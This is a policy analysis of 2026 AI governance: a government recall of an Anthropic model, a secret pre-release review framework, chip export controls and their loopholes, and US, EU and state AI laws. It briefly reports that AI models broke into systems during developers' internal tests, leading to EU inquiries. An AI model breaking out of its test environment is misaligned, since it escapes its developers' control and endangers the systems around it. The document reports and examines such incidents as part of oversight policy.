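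A May draft allowed reviews of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a developer releases a major model every two months, officials would receive each model before finishing a 90-day review of the previous one. A 30-day review fits between releases. Because the developer can work on the next model during the review, it could still release a model every two months, each a month later than planned.

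Open-weight developers would keep working during a one-month delay. If they normally match a closed model four to seven months after its release, the delay could shorten that gap to three to six months. It may still be worthwhile if officials and trusted partners use the time to fix software that the new model can break into.

The total wait could be much longer than 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and that the executive order does not limit how long those partners can have exclusive access. A developer could end that stage at any time, at least formally.

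Before the rules were ready, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that the company was doing this at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both Altman and the Axios report.

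The request almost certainly caused the delay, because OpenAI had planned to launch without one. OpenAI got approval in 12 days, compared with 18 for Anthropic, and no customer lost a model they were already using. Delaying a launch therefore seems much less disruptive than recalling a product. Even so, OpenAI told the government that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

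### An unpublished framework

The government finished its voluntary framework on time but has not published it. On October 30, it refused to release 30 records, including a seven-page document dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework in August and then sued for it. The government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

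Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who have discussed it with officials. Its request for early access applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). That probably includes the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might leave out those from Meta and SpaceX. The definition is loose enough that a developer and the White House could disagree about whether a model is covered.

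The government has good reason to keep some of the review framework secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on its hacking tests if it published them. But it could still publish a rough threshold so that companies know whether to expect a review, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest developers have already read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out. A smaller company about to reach the frontier can't easily prepare for a review if it hasn't seen the rules.

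It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to some American models, and the public could lose one of its best sources of independent test results.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials deciding who gets early access, a choice that developers used to make themselves. The White House denies that it approves private companies' models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they avoid the voluntary process. Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip the review, especially if someone later finds a safety problem.

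The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and argues that even the administration does not know what it would take to get a license. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, described the approvals as "opaque, almost vibes-based". A licensing law would normally set a standard, a deadline and a way to appeal, but developers now face much of the pressure of licensing without these protections.

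This pressure comes from developers anticipating another order, and it may matter more than the original order did. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but they gave developers a reason to submit their next models for review. Lutnick also kept the threat in place in his June 26 letter by reserving the right to change the license requirements and the list of approved users. The pressure would probably fade if a court rejected the legal theory behind the letter.

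Some critics thought the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department over contract terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

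The GPT-5.6 request is some evidence that retaliation was not the only motive, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government and still had to delay its launch. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, got an order, but it had already turned down a request. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily. Retaliation could still have made officials less patient, and without published criteria outsiders have little way to tell whether it did.

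Many of the critics want the government to have the power to withdraw or delay models, but under better rules. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models two days before the order. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favoritism. On the night of the order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer agrees that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but objects to a recall without formal testing or agreed thresholds.

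The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role and put CAISI in charge of evaluating models. Neither proposal would necessarily slow the first response. If emergency orders expired after two weeks unless officials published their evidence, Lutnick could still have acted on June 12, but he would have had to publish his evidence by June 26 to keep the order in force.

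### Models that an order cannot withdraw

Lutnick could get Fable 5 withdrawn because Anthropic is an American company that controls access to its models. He has no such authority over a Chinese developer, and no order can recall weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at certain chokepoints. Chips are the most familiar chokepoint.

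The government can block an American open-weight model only until its developer publishes the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, so the legal case would be stronger than it was against Anthropic. But the voluntary framework exempts American open-weight models, so officials might not learn of a dangerous one until anyone could download it. Commerce would then also have to deal with an exception for widely available software. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but says there is no reason to excuse their developers from reducing serious risks.

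The help with software flaws that prompted the Fable order was already available from a Chinese model when Lutnick sent the letter. Anthropic found that the model, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and reproduce the same exploit.

The 19-day withdrawal may have slightly delayed the spread of Fable 5's more advanced abilities. Open-weight models usually take roughly six to ten times as long to catch up. The withdrawal did not stop anyone from building a competing model, though it may have briefly prevented rivals from training on Fable's answers. It also cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 for defense, and the first to regain access waited two weeks.

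Repeating such orders could make the problem worse. War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable pauses push companies and governments toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 without warning might reasonably choose an open-weight model next time, even a somewhat weaker one, because no government could switch it off. Advance notice and clear grounds for withdrawal would give such customers less reason to leave.

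## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

The US Commerce Department cannot withdraw a Chinese company's model, but it can restrict the American chips that the company would use to train its next one. A chip rule can take effect overnight, as the order against Anthropic's models did. It affects releases much later, because developers keep the chips they already have and each of the main ways around the rules since 2022 has stayed open for about a year or more. OpenAI and Anthropic can still buy chips, so the controls could improve safety mainly by lengthening the diffusion lag.

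### Why a chip ban takes a year to delay a model

Training a large model uses thousands of specialized chips for months. An export ban stops a developer from adding chips, but the ones already in its data centers keep working.

In this invented example, a developer has 10,000 chips and trains each model on all its chips for six months. It plans to add 5,000 chips before each new model so that each can be larger than the last. One month into a training run, a foreign government bans further chip sales to the developer. The table measures work in chip-months (one chip running for one month) and counts months from the ban.

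| Model | Work needed | Planned release | Release under the ban | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, already in training | 60,000 chip-months | Month 5 | Month 5 | None |
| Second | 90,000 chip-months | Month 11 | Month 14 | 3 months |
| Third | 120,000 chip-months | Month 17 | Month 26 | 9 months |

Outsiders would see no effect until month 11, when the second model was due but not released. By the third model, the release interval would have doubled from six months to twelve. The developer could instead keep to its schedule by training smaller, weaker models.

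Losing rented chips would delay a developer sooner than the ban alone. If the developer had rented half of its 10,000 chips and the owner cut off access three months after the ban, even the first model would come out two months late.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until a US rule banned the sales in fall 2023. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, about thirteen months after the rule took effect, and the model was competitive with leading American ones.

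### Three years of rules and redesigned chips

The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, began with private letters to two American chip designers. In late August 2022 it told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licenses to sell certain chips to China, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls* (2022). The bureau's general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on October 7 and covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment.

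The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips without reducing their processing speed. It offered Chinese customers the first such chip, the A800, about a month after the rule, and the H800 the following March.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took until October 2023 to respond. In its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones. The rule dropped the test of connection speed and limited "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A second limit, on performance relative to the chip's size, stopped buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same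 power.

Some companies had asked for more notice before export controls took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A developer that expects a chip ban has a reason to buy as many chips as it can beforehand, which weakens the ban, whereas most other constraints give developers a reason to start complying early.

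Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 limits. The H20 is slow at training but good at running finished models, and Nvidia began taking orders for it in early 2024. In April 2025 the US government required a license to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licenses, and in August it agreed to do so for 15% of the revenue. In the invented example, a three-month ban would have caused no delay, because it would have ended before the developer needed its next chips.

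The US government later loosened the controls further. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance, if the government received 25% of the sales. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider applications case by case. US permission did not guarantee sales, because Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20.

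The most ambitious rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Companies had until May to comply with most of it, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty since then about which earlier guidance was still valid. In June 2026 BIS had to confirm that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere outside the United States, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*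 (2026).

| Way around the rules | Opened | Closed | Months open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower connections (A800, H800) | Nov 2022 | Nov 2023 | 12 |
| Purchases through foreign subsidiaries | Oct 2022 | Nov 2023 | 13 |
| The H20 chip | Early 2024 | Apr 2025, then reopened | About 14 |
| Renting chips in data centers abroad | Oct 2022 | Nov 2026 | 49 |

All four stayed open longer than the four to seven months that open-weight developers usually need to match a closed model. The last one stayed open for about four years, enough time for about eight major releases by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, which usually makes one every six months.

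### The rule on rented chips

In January 2009, BIS concluded in a legal opinion that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The opinion became a loophole in October 2022, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in another country and train its model there.

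In its October 2023 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were using data centers abroad. It asked cloud providers how it might regulate the practice, for instance by requiring them to verify their customers' identities. BIS took another 37 months to act. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the resulting rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. If the scandal prompted the rule, officials acted because of public embarrassment rather than the facts they already had in 2023.

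The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect four days later. Exporters now need a license for chips they know will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds, or a little over a third of the computing power DeepSeek used for V3.

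The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer's parent company is American. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that those that don't may "face future export restrictions".

Moonshot reacted to the announcement within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At November prices, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 Blackwell chips for a year. The effect on Moonshot's releases will take longer to appear, because canceling a contract for future computing power does not affect a model already in training elsewhere.

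The rule probably also has gaps. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work as a linked group, so a developer could stay below it by renting smaller clusters at unconnected sites. Those clusters would be of little use for one large training run but could serve many users. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, which gives customers a reason to hide who owns them.

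Some chips may be getting into China illegally. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers in China that use Nvidia's B300, a chip that US rules keep out of the country. Moonshot disputes the documents behind the report. If they are genuine, closing the rental loophole could increase demand for smuggled chips.

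### Signs of delay

The most direct evidence about release intervals is a forecast. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The gap also doubles in the invented example, so the forecast is plausible. But Moonshot may keep some access, and people close to a company may exaggerate the damage from a rule they want changed.

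Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One of the newspaper's sources said Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same source blamed the existing delay partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation (training on another model's answers). That delay began before the chip rule, so the rule is responsible for at most the months after December. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that flagship work at DeepSeek has stalled too.

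The interval between new base models should be a better measure of whether export controls are working than the number of releases, because a developer short of chips can keep releasing improved versions of an old base model for some time. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23, about three months after GLM-5.3, by building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.5 is to have about 3 trillion.

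Chip shortages also limit how many users a developer can serve after a release. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within four days of announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. The shortage did not stop the model from spreading, because Moonshot later published the weights and anyone with enough chips could run it. The shortage may have made publishing the weights more attractive, since other companies could then serve the users Moonshot had to turn away.

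K3 is also the best evidence that Chinese developers have kept up despite the controls. It came close to the leading American models in general use but was much weaker at hacking. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes that Moonshot did this with comparatively limited computing resources. But Yu also reports allegations that Moonshot used Nvidia hardware covered by the controls and improperly extracted capabilities from American models. If the allegations are true, K3's success is stronger evidence of how easy the controls were to get around than of how a developer would do without the chips.

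The next test will be Kimi K4. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that K4 would be significantly larger than K3 and that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for it. If Moonshot keeps to its usual release interval, K4 will come out around January 2027. Moonshot could have done most of K4's training before the rule took effect, so an on-time release would prove little, and the model after K4 will be more informative.

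### How much distillation and efficiency make up for fewer chips

Skeptics of the controls argue that Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with distillation or better engineering. An American developer may train a model for months to teach it a difficult skill. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a large collection of the first model's answers, and can gain much of that skill with less computing power. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) presents distillation as a new challenge for the chip restrictions and reports US officials' warnings that some forms of it could violate intellectual property protections.

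The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation matters a good deal, at least to Z.ai. If the company could have done as well without answers from American models, better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic would not have slowed it. But that evidence comes from one anonymous source, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying.

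Even when nobody blocks it, distillation can shorten a follower's lag but can't put the follower ahead. The follower can't copy a model before getting access to it, and it still needs chips to train on the model's answers. Distillation should also be harder with a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations.

Efficiency gains are harder to stop. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. In the invented example, a method that cut the work for the second model by a third would bring it back to 60,000 chip-months, and the developer would release the model on time despite the ban. But an unrestricted rival with 15,000 chips could use the same method to finish in four months. Better methods can therefore let a restricted developer keep to its schedule but still leave it behind an unrestricted rival that adopts them too.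 Z.ai makes that adoption easier by publishing its models for anyone to study.

The main uncertainty is how much each shortcut contributed to past Chinese models, and the next year may not settle it. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, in The Information, describes the US government and American developers tightening restrictions at the same time. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will be difficult to tell whether the chip rule or the developers' safeguards contributed more to the slowdown. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic can tighten their safeguards within days, without waiting for the Commerce Department.

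### Slowing followers instead of leaders

Commerce designed the controls to hold back China's military, so any benefit for AI safety is a side effect. They don't delay the next OpenAI or Anthropic model or make it safer. The November rule may help American developers slightly by freeing up chips. According to The Business Times, Asian data centers have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later.

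A longer diffusion lag would still give slower constraints more time to take effect. Suppose one developer publishes all the strong open-weight models, releasing one every six months, and each matches closed models that are at least four months old. An open-weight match would then appear four to ten months after a closed model's release, depending on when the closed model came out. A regulator that needs six months would act before the match appeared for two-thirds of closed models. If the open-weight developer released only once a year, the wait would be four to sixteen months, and the regulator would act in time for five-sixths of them.

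The real gain would be smaller if other developers published similar models. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all face the same controls, but an American company could publish an equally capable model without needing an export license for its chips. The controls also do not stop criminals from using models that are already public, since many could rent enough computing power to run one.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the combined effect could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, only two months more than the top of the recent range. Two extra months would help an agency that is nearly ready to act, but not a legislature that needs two years.

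### Chinese chips and a harder race

A common objection is that the controls will lead China to make its own chips, leaving the United States with no supply to restrict. People have raised this concern since the controls began. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products whose export the rule blocked. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and was keeping the controls as focused as possible.

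The controls give Chinese chipmakers a larger market, though restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how quickly they can supply it. So far the supply seems inadequate. Four years after the first rule, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), in Europe. A company with enough good chips at home would have little reason to look abroad. The objection may well prove right over a decade, in which case the controls would lengthen the lag only for some years.

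The loopholes made that trade-off worse. From 2022 onward, Chinese companies had reason to invest in domestic chips because they knew the US government might cut off their supply at any time, but they could still rent American chips. Closing the rental loophole in 2023 would have given Chinese chipmakers a similar incentive and slowed Chinese models three years sooner.

The controls could also make the United States and China less willing to cooperate on safety. Yu reports that the dispute over Kimi K3 has put cooperation on AI at risk. American officials would need Beijing's help to stop a Chinese developer from publishing dangerous weights. If the controls make that help less likely, a few extra months of diffusion lag may not be worth it.

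## Legislation and the powers it leaves in place

Chip controls may give slower institutions a few extra months, but legislatures have taken one to five years to turn a proposal into a rule that binds AI developers. Once in force, a rule can work much faster. New York's RAISE Act will take effect 22 months after its introduction, and large developers will then have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. For every incident after the law takes effect, the 72-hour deadline matters more than the 22 months, which are what people usually have in mind when they call legislation too slow for AI.

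### From proposal to binding rule

| Law | Count starts | Duties begin | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Aug 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement of those duties | Apr 2021 | Aug 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Apr 2021 | Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 | 79 and 87 |
| EU ban on sexualized-image tools | Jan 2026 | Dec 2026 | 11 |
| California SB 1047 | Feb 2024 | Never (vetoed Sep 2024) | – |
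| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Jan 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315, first duties | Jun 2026 | Jan 2027 | 6 |
| Illinois SB 315, safety frameworks and audits | Jun 2026 | Jan 2028 | 18 |

Most rows measure time from a bill's introduction. The Illinois rows start on June 26, 2026, when the legislature sent SB 315 to the governor, so they leave out the months before that. The row for the image ban starts with the first news reports about Grok.

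The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt with AI built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Negotiators were still arguing about the most capable models in the last weeks of talks in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

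The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, are taking longer still. The first of them were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed them to December 2027, with a second group to follow in August 2028. Companies that had prepared early spent money sooner than they needed to, and those that had ignored the original deadline lost nothing, so both now have less reason to prepare early for the next one.

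The same amendment contains the ban on sexualized-image tools. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, so legislators could add the ban to a bill already in progress. The ban became law in under seven months and began to apply four months later. Even a rule that slow could be useful, because xAI's own restrictions had not stopped Grok from making such images in private.

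In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to the industry association CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that state bills written after the veto emphasize transparency more and liability less. Even so, Center Forward (2026) describes SB 53 as the most comprehensive AI law in any US state at the time. SB 53 took effect 12 months after it was introduced and 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

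New York's legislature was quicker than California's, passing the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul then took six months to sign it, and it takes effect a year after that.

Illinois modeled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, the Daily Herald reports. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027, but the requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. Skadden points out that the later start gives developers time to build a compliance program.

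Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. If so, the country got its first binding rules from California, the fastest of the three, which took twelve months to act. Even in that time, OpenAI or Anthropic makes about six releases, and open-weight developers usually need less time than that to match a closed model.

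### Deadlines written into the laws

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give it 72 hours. Under either deadline, officials would usually receive the report before the next major model comes out.

But both deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, and in 2026 learning of it was the slowest stage. A 72-hour deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face break-in any sooner, since it did so a day after understanding it. The deadline could have made more difference at Google, which stayed silent for about seven weeks.

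California's law was already in force, but it may not have covered either case. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only when someone dies or is injured, and its other categories fit the break-ins poorly. Developers also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public, so a confidential report from OpenAI would have led Anthropic to search its own records only if officials had passed on the warning.

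Audits are slower. The average wait for a yearly audit is six months, the same as for a yearly insurance renewal, so audits, like renewals, are better suited to checking practices that outlast a model. Illinois will require audits only from developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

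The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales equals about eleven days' revenue for any company and is much harder to treat as a routine expense.

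### The first test of the EU's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. It got these powers twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By mid-October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Euronews called this the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

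As of December 6, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the inquiry has not yet produced a fine or an order under the Act. In that time, OpenAI has released at least two major models and, under pressure from the scandal, changed how it isolates and monitors its tests. An investigation could still establish whether those changes are adequate and whether the law requires them of all developers.

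The companies may have a good defense, because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during internal tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far. The companies may also be able to argue that the Commission did not yet have the power to fine them when the break-ins happened, although their duties had already begun.

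If the exemption covers internal tests, the Commission will have little power over a model in the months when only its developer uses it.

Older laws have produced faster results. The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, more than six years after it was proposed, so it was already in force when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority used it to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding clearer privacy notices and an age check. The authority did not impose a fine until December 2024, and OpenAI appealed.

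The Italian order came four months after ChatGPT was released, and the US order against Fable 5 came three days after that model was released. In both cases, officials already had the legal power to act and used it before finishing an investigation. The Commission also has a legal power, but is gathering evidence first. When a law is already in force, officials don't have to wait years for one to pass, but they can still take months to decide whether to use it.

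### What wears a standing power down

A threshold in a statute can go out of date before anyone enforces it. Critics of SB 1047 warned that its fixed limit on computing power might capture routine models and miss smaller ones that reached dangerous capabilities more efficiently, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) also criticized such thresholds, predicting that many more models than legislators intended would soon pass them. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models instead fell below the limit in SB 53. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models has passed the limit, but duties that apply to each new frontier model could miss some of its best ones.

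Revenue thresholds have a different gap. A company that publishes its weights for free could release a very capable model and earn far less than the $500 million that triggers an audit in Illinois.

Legislators can reduce this problem by letting officials update the law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Verfassungsblog recommended broad powers of this kind to update the list of high-risk uses, though it acknowledged that they would somewhat reduce democratic legitimacy. In California, the technology department can only recommend changes to SB 53, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt them.

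Staffing is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Developing the methods and certifying the assessors will take several years. Dickinson and Frazier similarly argue that audits and disclosures create only an appearance of oversight if nobody at the agency can judge them.

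Courts can also delay or cancel an order. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks of requiring government approval before a US developer releases a model. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this requirement if Congress clearly authorized it. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency cannot use a vague old statute to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Approval rules should also state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that a company can't claim the government denied it due process.

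Mark and Scher are more worried that the procedures agencies must follow to write rules may take too long for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how these procedures have become so burdensome that many agencies issue informal guidance instead. This weakens the case for delegation, because an agency with the power to update a threshold may still take years to do it. Congress could write a faster procedure into the statute, but developers would then have less chance to point out mistakes before a rule took effect.

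### Three bills before Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Members have since made stronger proposals, three of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals.

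Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and draft text on December 2. Almost as soon as the bill became law, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most of the other measures would start 18 months later, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. At the current pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release about nine models in that time, and if METR's trend held, the best models would handle tasks 32 times as long.

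Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require officials to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. The model would stay off the market until then, even if officials were slow or had not yet noticed a danger. Under an emergency power, by contrast, a dangerous model stays on sale until officials stop it.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced its first version on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July version also had an emergency power, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section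 by Section* (2026). A violation that lasted from one major release to the next could cost about $60 million, twenty times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. But without a safety standard to cite, officials who wanted to block a model would have to prove that it was too dangerous, and a court might well disagree.

Judged only on speed, SAFE's emergency power looks the most useful, because it would not depend on a new system of standards and tests. The secretary might have little evidence to act on in the first 18 months, just as Commerce had little when it ordered Fable 5 off the market in June. Even so, a power that Congress designed for AI, with limits and due process, would be better than another stretched reading of export law.

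None of these bills can help soon. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If Congress then moved as fast as California did on SB 53, which took nine months from introduction to signature, SAFE's emergency power would take effect around October 2027 and most of its other measures around April 2029. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

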